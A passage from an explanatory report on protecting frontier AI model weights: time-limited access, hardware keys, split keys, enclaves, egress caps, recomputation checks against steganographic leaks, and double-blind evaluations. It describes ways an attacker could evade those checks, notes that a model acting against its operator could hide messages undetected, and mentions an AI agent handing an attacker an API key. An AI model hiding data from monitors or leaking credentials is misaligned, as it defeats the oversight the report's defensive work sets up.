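After both machines pass every check, the developer must still decide who may use the connection, for what purpose and until when. The engineer debugging the garbled answers is the hard case because her tool can read every weight. An evaluator's session goes through most of the same stages, but with less at risk.

### Asking for access

Her request should name the model version, the server, the tool she wants to run and when her access ends. The approver first has to check whether she could use one of the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends instead, but none of them would work for her debugging session.

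Exemptions from safeguards need an end date as much as accounts do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the filters and their logging on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. It stayed on from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the exemption had expired every month, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it.

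### Logging in with a hardware key

The engineer logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop. When she registered it, the device made a key pair and gave the login server the public key. At each login, the server sends a random number, she touches the device, and it signs the number together with the web address her browser is connected to. If a thief lures her to a fake login page, the signature covers the fake page's address, and the real server rejects it. A six-digit code from a phone lacks this protection because it works for whoever enters it first.

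This login should let her laptop request a short-lived certificate from the company's own certificate authority, rather than open the model's server directly. The laptop makes a fresh key pair, keeps the private key in its security chip and sends the public key to the authority. If her approval still stands, the authority signs a certificate that names her, the one server she may reach and an expiry time one hour later. The laptop requests a new certificate before the old one expires, and the authority checks her approval again each time. If her manager withdraws the approval at 9:30, the next renewal fails without anyone having to find the old certificate.

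An hour after the certificate authority breaks down, nobody can log in, including the people who have to repair it. Companies therefore keep an emergency credential in a safe and set an alarm to go off whenever someone uses it. Malware on the user's laptop is a harder problem, since it can wait until she has touched her security key and then act through her session.

### Credentials that work only with a key

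Many services identify a program by a token, a long string that the program attaches to each request. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. A key-bound token contains the fingerprint of a public key, and the server accepts it only from a client that proves it has the matching private key. A client can prove this in two common ways.

With mutual TLS, the server compares the fingerprint of the client's certificate with the fingerprint in the token. A thief who has only the token can't complete a handshake with that certificate.

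With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023, the client signs a short statement for each request. The statement contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. This suits systems in which a proxy ends the TLS connection before the request reaches the application. The statement does not normally cover the body of the request, so DPoP does not prove that the question arrived unaltered. Someone with brief control of the client could also make it sign statements with future dates and use them later. The server can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a random number that the server recently issued.

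### The Drift theft

The tokens stolen from the Drift chatbot in August 2025 had no such binding. Customers of Drift's owner, Salesloft, had connected the chatbot to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another a token instead of a password. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stored code, and later got into Drift's cloud servers and took the customers' tokens.

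From 8 to 18 August the attacker used Drift's tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Salesforce's servers accepted the requests because the tokens were valid. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and had to replace them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough here, because Drift also held refresh tokens. OAuth services often issue these longer-lasting tokens, which can be used to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. Binding the tokens to private keys would have helped only if Drift had kept the keys in separate hardware, because the attacker would have stolen any keys stored in a file beside the tokens. Even then, the attacker could have obtained signatures from the hardware while inside Drift's servers, but only until Salesloft locked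 the attacker out.

### How long a stolen credential works

Let L be the time left before a credential expires, D the time until someone detects the theft, and R the time revocation needs to reach every server. The thief can open new connections for

exposure = min(L, D + R)

Suppose a thief copies a credential just after it was issued.

| What happens | 90-day token | One-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
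| Nobody ever detects the theft | 90 days | 1 hour |
| Detection after 20 days, revocation in 2 hours | 20 days and 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Detection after 10 minutes, revocation in 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

A short lifetime matters most where detection is slow, as it usually is. In a second incident that The Next Web reports, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. But the contractors' route in had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. A faster response would have shortened that two-week exposure by less than half a percent.

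The formula applies only when a thief who steals one copy cannot get another. If the key had expired every hour, the contractors would have had to exploit the flaw again each hour, leaving more traces but still getting in. The attacker who got METR's key by asking one of its AI agents for it used about $1,200 of credits an hour on average. A one-hour key would have limited the loss to about that amount only if the agent had not given the attacker the next one.

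An hour can be long enough to copy a frontier model's weights. A connection of ten gigabits per second carries 4.5 terabytes in that time, and RAND assumed in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes. Short-lived credentials therefore have to be combined with a limit on bandwidth.

Caching also slows revocation, because servers often store a credential's valid status for a few minutes instead of checking the central list on every request. Those minutes are part of R. Administrators must also choose what a server does when it can't reach the list. Refusing everyone is safer for a server that holds weights, but a network fault can then stop work.

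### Connections that outlive their credentials

TLS checks certificates during the handshake and SSH checks them at login, but neither normally checks them again while the connection stays open. An engineer whose certificate expires at 10:00 can connect at 9:59 and still be connected days later, and so can a thief using her credentials. Revoking the certificate does not close a connection that is already open.

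A maximum session age limits how long a connection can outlast the certificate used to open it. If the server ends every connection after four hours, even an active one, a thief with a stolen one-hour certificate gets at most five hours of access, by connecting just before the certificate expires. An idle timeout doesn't guarantee this limit, because a thief's program can keep the connection active by sending a harmless message every minute. Servers should also list open connections by user, so that revoking someone's access ends all of them at once. The same controls should apply to resumption tickets.

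Programs can keep running after the connection that started them closes. An engineer might leave a job running overnight that copies numbers into a file, or schedule one for next week. To prevent this, the system has to label every program with the session that started it and stop all of that session's programs when it ends. It should warn her 15 minutes before, because cutting off a debugger halfway through a step may crash the model she is trying to repair.

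### Requiring a second person

Dual authorisation means that one stolen account or dishonest employee is not enough to gain access. The simplest version is software that holds a request until a second person approves it. That person should approve the exact command and software version, because malware on the engineer's laptop could show an approver one request and send another. The weakness is that an administrator who can edit the approval software's rules or database can approve anything alone.

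Splitting the key removes that administrator's power. The company encrypts the stored weights and divides the decryption key into shares, so that no software setting can replace a missing share. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Take the number 17 as the key and calculate mod 23, as in the Diffie-Hellman example. A trusted machine picks a random slope, here 5, and computes points on the line f(x) = 17 + 5x:

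- custodian 1 gets f(1) = 22
- custodian 2 gets f(2) = 27 mod 23 = 4
- custodian 3 gets f(3) = 32 mod 23 = 9

The machine then erases the key and the slope. Any two custodians can recover the key. For example, custodians 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 4 − 22 = −18, which is 5 mod 23. They then go back one step from the first point to get the key, 22 − 5 = 17. On their own, custodian 2 knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2. Exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 22, so custodian 2 can't learn anything about the key from that share. Real systems use the same method with 256-bit keys.

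Requiring two of three key shares also lets work continue when one custodian is ill. Suppose each custodian has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a share to a thief. If all three held the whole key instead, the chance of at least one copy leaking would be 5.9 percent per year. With shares, a thief needs two, and the chance falls to 0.12 percent. This assumes the thefts are independent, which is optimistic if the custodians use the same type of laptop and install the same faulty update.

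### Releasing the key only to a checked machine

Someone has to put the two shares together, and whoever does so could keep the key. An enclave can do it instead, with a valid attestation report as the condition:

1. The enclave starts the approved debugging software and makes a key pair.
2. It puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report, along with a fresh nonce from each custodian.
3. Each custodian's machine checks the report and compares the software, the model version and the end time with the approved request.
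4. Two custodians encrypt their shares with the enclave's public key and send them.
5. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.

No person sees the whole key. The custodians' machines reject an enclave that restarts with altered software. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services offer a simpler version in which one key service checks the enclave's attestation report, but this makes that service a single point of trust.

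This procedure does not limit what the approved software can do. If the software includes an unrestricted debugger, the engineer can use it to read the weights, even though the procedure protects them from everyone else.

### What Anthropic and the draft SL5 standard require

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an approval process run by software. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also enforces session timeouts. It acknowledged that it still had exceptions and bypasses to remove.

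Also in May 2025, the company narrowed the range of threats ASL-3 covers. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). A revised footnote excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. By that definition the engineer is a sophisticated insider, however little she knows about theft. The two-person rule may well stop her, but ASL-3 doesn't guarantee that it will. The rule's clearest benefit is against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

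Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every company limit the ability of even its chief executive and most privileged engineers to get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic says it can't commit to this on its own.

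By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and by models. Logs can expose a slow theft in progress, but they can't bring back stolen weights, so they don't replace a second person's approval. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company reconstructed mostly from public documents and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast AI agents act. They also found no named owner of access policy in the public record, though companies may have one internally. Without an owner, exceptions can accumulate because reviewers judge each change separately and nobody judges their combined effect.

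Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, through split keys or an approval system. At least one of them must be a "custodian" from the highest of five staff levels. Custodians undergo interviews and a new background check every 13 months, and they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. According to the draft, private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments do, which is one reason for requiring two people.

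The draft also bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network where the weights are in use. Each one is a group of machines in one building, not the processor feature also called an enclave. Only code that has passed testing and been signed may run there, so the engineer's step-by-step session would be forbidden. She could instead write a diagnostic program, submit it and read the result. Someone could still combine several harmless signed programs into a harmful sequence, and according to the draft, current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

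### The cost in research speed

No company has published a figure for how much these rules slow work down. Approval alone probably takes little time. If the engineer needs four approvals a day and waits ten minutes for each, she loses 40 minutes, or less if she has other work to do meanwhile.

The ban on interactive work slows debugging much more, because each answer suggests the next question. Suppose diagnosing a fault takes 20 answers. At one minute each, a live session takes 20 minutes. If each answer instead requires a program that takes two hours to test and sign, the work takes 40 hours. These numbers are invented, but the ratio depends mainly on how long review takes, so faster, partly automated review is the obvious investment. A library of approved diagnostics would also help, as would reproducing the fault on a less sensitive model, since the draft SL5 standard allows quick experiments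 outside the Weight Enclaves.

There is little published evidence on how much security controls slow work. In 2025 Anthropic said that stricter review of code changes, with Claude helping, had not significantly slowed its engineers, but this concerns code review, not access to weights. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much they reduced productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It did not release the results. A company that found only a small loss would have a reason to publicise it, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that the loss is considerable.

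### Closing the session

When the engineer has found the fault, administrators should first revoke her certificate and approval so that she, or a thief using her laptop, can't reconnect while they clean up. Then they end her open connections and stop any programs she started. Finally, both machines erase the session keys and resumption secrets, and the enclave shuts down, which destroys its copy of the weights key.

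Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk for some time, and backups may hold another copy. If the system encrypted an evaluator's working files with a key made for a single session, erasing that key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. The same method can work for an evaluator's fine-tuned copy of a model.

When a custodian leaves the company, the remaining ones need new shares. A machine can draw a new random line through the same key, for example 17 + 8x, which gives the shares 2, 10 and 18. Combining an old share with a new one then gives the wrong key. The old 22 from custodian 1 and the new 18 from custodian 3 produce 1 instead of 17. But two former custodians who kept their old shares could still recover 17, so after a second departure the company should encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy the old files.

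Unused accounts are dangerous because nobody notices when a thief starts using them. Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the principles behind their recommended controls. In practice, this means setting each evaluator account to expire when the contract ends and disabling any account that has been idle for, say, 30 days. Software accounts need the same rules, and each needs a named person responsible for it.

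Before the first request, the developer and evaluator should agree on who keeps the transcripts. The developer wants the transcripts so it can investigate misuse, but they contain the evaluator's secret questions. One workable compromise is for the developer to keep the times, account names and amounts of data, and for the evaluator to keep the text for an agreed period. In case the developer needs the text after an incident, the two can store an encrypted copy and split its key so that neither can open it alone.

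A drill shows whether revocation works. An administrator creates a test account with the same rights as a real evaluator, and then:

1. opens a connection and keeps it busy
2. starts a background job
3. saves a resumption ticket and copies the token to a second computer
4. asks the staff on duty to revoke the account, without telling them what is running
5. records when each of these stops working

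The longest of those times is the real value of R. Anything still working the next morning is a fault to repair. Administrators should repeat the drill after every change to the login system, and sometimes on a weekend, when the people who can revoke access may not be at work.

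## Capping how much data can leave

An egress cap limits how many bits can leave the protected area in a given time, whoever sends them. It would limit what the engineer with the approved debugging session could take if she decided to steal the model. None of the earlier checks would stop her, because her certificate is valid, a colleague has authorised the session, and the enclave is running the software it reported. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

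### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending out a complete copy takes at least 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 3.2 Mbit/s | 29 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

The cap has to leave room for the model's answers, so it can't be as low as a security team would like. A thousand streams of text at 100 tokens a second, with about 4 bytes per token, need 3.2 Mbit/s. An attacker who controlled the servers and used all of that bandwidth to send out the weights could move the whole terabyte in 29 days. Large commercial services need far more bandwidth. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that traffic in and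 out of a provider's data centres often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. If 300 gigabytes a day can go out, a terabyte can leave in a little over three days.

The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the site. If an attacker took over 10,000 servers, each capped at 1 Mbit/s, they could together send 10 Gbit/s, enough to send out the whole model in 13 minutes.

Research from January 2026 found that weights can be compressed enough to greatly shorten all these times, so a cap based on the full file size is too high.

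### The network in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues design a whole network around such a cap in version 0.1 of their standard, from March 2026. The network is air-gapped, meaning nothing connects it to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. It can span several sites, including a city office, but every machine on it must be in a room built to rules adapted from those of US intelligence agencies. Nobody may bring a wireless device into these rooms.

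The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. Approved code and requests can enter them, but hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. The draft also calls for monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden messages, but the hardware limit should hold even if the monitoring misses everything. No network cable may link two Weight Enclaves directly. Anything too large for the cap, such as a copy of the weights for a second site, has to travel on encrypted disks.

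The wider network's traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. If one device has a backdoor or faulty firmware, the other still protects the data. When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the secure rooms, it also needs physically protected cabling, even if it is encrypted.

The draft leaves open whether any of these measures can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. If they can't, bulk data would have to move between sites on disks, and training one model across several data centres might become impractical. As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites could exchange training updates by courier once a day. A courier carrying 1 terabyte a day moves as much data as a steady 93 Mbit/s link, so the delay is a bigger obstacle than the volume.

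The draft says a company should derive the cap from the model's size and the attackers the company expects, but it gives no figure. The design can't serve customers over the internet, so it suits models that a company uses internally. The draft's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research.

### What Anthropic has said about its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit how much data can leave its network, as one of more than 100 security measures. If bandwidth use looked unusual, security systems could block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped its security team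 detect other problems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed less, saying that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A later report on Mythos Preview repeated this wording. Anthropic's August report again listed egress limits among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have a caveat. The announcement and the February report don't give a rate either. Their wording suggests that Anthropic uses the limits mainly to gain time for detection, which is a weaker protection than the hard cap in the SL5 draft.

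Anthropic also has to move weights for legitimate reasons. In February it offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and three outside cloud platforms, and every data centre that runs the model needs a copy. A cap tight enough to prevent theft would also block these transfers, so they need a separate route with its own approvals.

### When outputs are larger than the weights

A cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people need. The SL5 draft states this assumption and says that a company needs other controls where it fails. It holds for text but fails for activations. In a model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, a full set of activations takes

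80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes per token, compared with 4 bytes for the token's text. A researcher who exports the activations for a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, takes out 1.3 terabytes. That is more than the weights themselves. A cap that lets this file out in a day would also let the model out in a day, while a cap of 1 Mbit/s would hold up the researcher for ten seconds on every token. Generated video causes a similar problem, because a single stream can need several megabits a second.

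The solution is to analyse the data inside the protected area and export only the result. If a probe turns each token's activations into one 2-byte score, a million tokens produce 2 megabytes, which pass through a 1 Mbit/s cap in 16 seconds. The SL5 draft recommends this approach and suggests removing the model's reasoning text from answers before they leave. A malicious program could still send 2 megabytes of weights disguised as scores, but it would have to do so 500,000 times to export the whole model.

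Like the ban on interactive debugging, this slows exploratory research, because researchers must write another program for every new idea. Evaluators with white-box access face the same restriction, and someone may also review what their programs export.

### Tighter caps through compression

Compressing the answers lets a company lower the cap without serving fewer people. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compress them with a small language model that both the sender and the receiver have. The model predicts each token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction. A token with predicted probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

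A general model with 7 billion weights compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their size as plain token numbers. Small add-ons trained on particular topics brought this down to 9 percent, or 10 percent when software had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. On competition mathematics, asking the large model to rewrite its answer more concisely before compression reduced the compressed size from 7.3 to 3.9 percent.

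If compression shrank the thousand streams to a tenth of their size, the cap could fall from 3.2 to 0.32 Mbit/s, and moving a terabyte would take 290 days. A thief can compress too, but weights are generally harder to compress than text. The method is fragile because both computers must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference at one token can garble everything after it.

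The ten bits in the paper's title come from a more extreme method. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the cap, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus, a larger model inside the cap, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. With this method, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not on easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

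These results overstate what the ten bits achieve, because Opus could see the correct solution while it answered, which would not be possible in real use. Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. It recovered 19 percent alone and 23 percent with Opus on school mathematics problems, and 11 percent alone and 7 percent with Opus on competition problems. Ordinary compression is more useful for a company that needs a lower cap today, provided the company can solve the rounding problem.

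### Checking answers against a recomputed copy

An attacker who controls the servers can run software that hides data in the word choices of fluent answers, a practice called steganography. An accomplice posing as a customer can then decode the answers. Filters that look for strange text are therefore easy to evade. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues instead check whether the model would have written the answer.

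This is possible because a model's randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines its later random choices. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should choose nearly the same tokens again. Small differences remain because computers round intermediate results, so a sum can vary with the order of its additions, and that order can depend on how many requests the server handles at once. When the researchers ran OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with one prompt and one seed, about 95 percent of the positions they recorded had only one continuation. For a Llama model on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8 percent.

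The check has four steps:

1. The gateway through which answers leave records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, so that an attacker can't predict which answers it will check. It feeds prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
3. For each token, the server estimates how likely an honest machine was to choose it, given the seed and normal rounding differences. It also checks whether the token was among the model's top few choices.
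4. If an account or machine produces too many unlikely tokens, security staff investigate. A stricter system can hold every answer until it passes, and generate it again if it fails.

An attacker who wants to avoid alarms can use only tokens that the check accepts. If the check accepts n tokens at a position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ n bits. That is 0 bits for one token, 1 bit for two, and about 17 bits for a free choice from 100,000. In the experiments, rounding caused the check to accept more than one token at only about 2 percent of positions. If it accepted two tokens at each of these, an answer could carry an average of about 0.02 bits per token.

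The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, a Qwen model, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity, making a theft at least 200 times slower. A theft that would take 29 days with the thousand streams would take about 16 years at that rate.

The paper reports a false alarm rate below 1 percent in its abstract but 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. If these are shares of tokens, a 500-token answer would contain up to five false alarms on average at the first rate, and about one answer in 20 would contain a false alarm at the second. A company would have to measure its own rate before letting the check block answers automatically.

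Rechecking one answer in a hundred would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the computing bill, because a model can process existing text about three to five times as efficiently as it can generate new text. Small samples can be enough. If 1 percent of messages contain stolen data, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. But the 200-fold slowdown applies only to an attacker who tries to pass every check. An attacker who accepts the risk of detection can put much more stolen data into each answer until a check catches it.

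The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it is another target. It can have a much tighter cap than the main servers because it sends out only verdicts. The method also depends on complete logs and on seeds that the attacker can't choose. An attacker who could pick seeds could try many and send whichever correctly generated answer happened to contain the data they wanted to leak.

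The check has two gaps that matter for frontier models. Many commercial services speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects, and the experiments did not cover this. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which would give an attacker more room to hide data. The check also can't detect a model that hides messages in its own answers, as a model acting against its operator might, because the trusted copy would choose the same words.

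### What gets through a cap

A data cap does not stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the rival's model clearly better at high-risk tasks. At 2,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts total 80 megabytes, which would take 11 minutes to send under a 1 Mbit/s cap. Other defences have to reduce how much a rival's model can learn from each answer. Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning, and for its Fable 5 model it also paraphrases the text written between actions. This made the transcripts less useful for training on coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. The report calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

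A cap also lets through short secrets, such as encryption keys, passwords and research ideas. A 256-bit key crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an attacker who copies encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup service and then needs only the key from the main servers. A company therefore has to cap its backup systems too, and keep keys in hardware that does not release them.

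A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. It also doesn't count information that an insider could encode in the timing of messages. Sending answers at a steady pace prevents most of this leakage.

### Setting and testing the number

The first job is to list every route out of the protected area, including logs, backups, monitoring tools and software that reports its own crashes. The security team then chooses how long a theft should take. If S is the size of the weights in bits, T is that time in seconds and m is a safety margin for compression and mistakes, the cap should be no higher than

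S ÷ (m × T)

For a 1-terabyte model, a margin of 10 and a theft time of 180 days, this gives about 51,000 bits per second, enough for only 16 uncompressed streams. If the team trusts its monitoring to detect and stop any theft within five days, the cap can rise to 1.85 Mbit/s, enough for 578 streams, but the security of the weights then depends on that monitoring. For a model that will be obsolete in six months, 180 days is the safer choice. A company that can't work within the lower cap can compress its answers, move more processing inside or serve fewer people from that site.

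The device that enforces the cap should sit outside the machines it limits, and raising the cap should require two people. The team should also keep a running total of the data that has left since the model's weights were created, because daily amounts that look harmless can add up to a complete copy.

Thiergart and colleagues require regular exfiltration tests but let each organisation decide how often. The team can put a large file of random numbers where the weights would be and try to send it out through every route at once, from many machines, without warning the staff on duty. A separate meter outside the boundary measures how much data arrives. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, no more than 450 megabytes should arrive in an hour. If more does, some route bypasses the cap, and the team has to find it before loading the real weights. The team should also cut the power to the limiting device during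 the test, since traffic must stop when it fails. Smaller checks can run automatically after each network change, as Anthropic's do to confirm that machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't.

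## Running an evaluation where neither side sees the other's secrets

An egress cap protects the developer's weights but not the evaluator's questions, which the developer's servers normally decrypt before the model answers them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test designed to protect both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google could not see the test prompts. The technical paper by Trask and colleagues explains how the test worked and is more cautious about how far it succeeded.

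### One enclave for two parties

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the evaluator share an enclave, and each needs protection from the other as well as from the machine's owner.

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, prints the name of the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts it in an enclave, both check the signed report, and each sends in a number. This works because both can read the whole program beforehand.

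A developer and an evaluator can't show each other everything. The inference code, which runs the model, reveals the model's architecture, and the grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But any neural network is built from simple public operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, and the secret is only in how the developer combines them. The developer can black out the sensitive lines of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those lines call only functions from an approved list. The list can allow multiplying arrays but not opening a network connection. The evaluator doesn't know what the hidden lines calculate but has good reason to believe they can't send its test questions anywhere. The evaluator can black out parts of its own code, subject to the same check.

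The list restricts where data can go but not what the hidden code does with it. A developer could use permitted arithmetic to build an extra filter that makes the model look safer than the version customers get, and the evaluator would not see the filter.

### The procedure

PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates the work.

1. The two sides agree on the test. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and evaluation code.
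2. One side launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off. The enclave's operating system has no screen, keyboard or remote login, so nobody can log in and change the software after the chip has measured it.
3. Each side requests the signed attestation report and checks it.
4. They exchange mock versions. A mock benchmark might have the right columns but invented questions, and a mock model might accept text and return nonsense. Each side can then debug its code without the real thing. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
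5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code to the enclave over its own encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code, with the redactions and the tool's confirmation, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code.
8. The enclave sends the results to whichever side, or both, the parties chose when they submitted the code.
9. The enclave shuts down.

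The two sides should negotiate step 8 most carefully, because the results are the only thing that is supposed to leave. The developer can learn almost nothing about the questions from an average score, but can read all of them in a full transcript. Results that are harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. For example, someone who has the average score for 100 questions and the average for 99 of them can calculate the score on the remaining one.

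### The Gemini pilot

In the first run, AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, which keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor with TDX and a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory and its own confidential mode.

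AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff graded. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses in either run.

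Nobody published a score from the pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with a little numerical data. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can be carried out, but outsiders learned nothing about Gemini's safety from it. The model was an easy choice. It was the cheapest in its family and had been on general sale for about a year, although the partners call it "frontier-class". Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

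### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues name three shortcomings, and all of them weaken the protection of the evaluator's prompts.

Google's inference code contained proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace with open-source ones. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", which AVERI knew and accepted. This unseen code could read the prompts once they were inside the enclave, so AVERI had to trust that Google's engineers hadn't written anything that copied them out. Google's model server communicated with the other software through a channel between programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection, but the paper doesn't mention a separate barrier that would have stopped it from opening one.

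The enclave's operating system comes from Google too. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had published, but not that Google had built that system from the published source. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because engineers can often keep signatures in a separate file and make the rest reproducible.

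The most serious shortcoming is that Google's own services verified the attestation report and signed the result. Defeating an enclave normally takes both the cloud provider and the chip maker, but in this pilot Google could in principle have done it alone by issuing a favourable result for an altered machine, and it also had physical access to the hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a way to reduce this dependence on the cloud provider, using the same kind of equipment (an Intel processor with TDX and an H100 GPU). It gives users separately verifiable roots of trust and a tamper-proof log of the software. In a prototype serving a small Llama model, it increased GPU computing time per request by less than 10%.

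Google took much less risk. Its weights stayed in its own data centres, on machines its staff controlled, so the pilot hardly tested whether a developer would trust an enclave to protect its model in someone else's data centre. Half of the paper's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, but the paper describes the pilot's shortcomings plainly.

These protections are probably good enough for the problem the partners set out to solve. Google had no readable copy of the prompts that could slip into training data by accident. To steal them, Google employees would have had to subvert their own company's systems for a few test questions. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. But a government with classified questions about weapons has more to lose and should wait until someone other than the developer verifies the report.

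The published procedure also has no step to confirm that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use, so an evaluator might test a safer version without knowing it.

### The trials of 2024 and 2025

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes PySyft's first trial of this kind, in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial was a rehearsal that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

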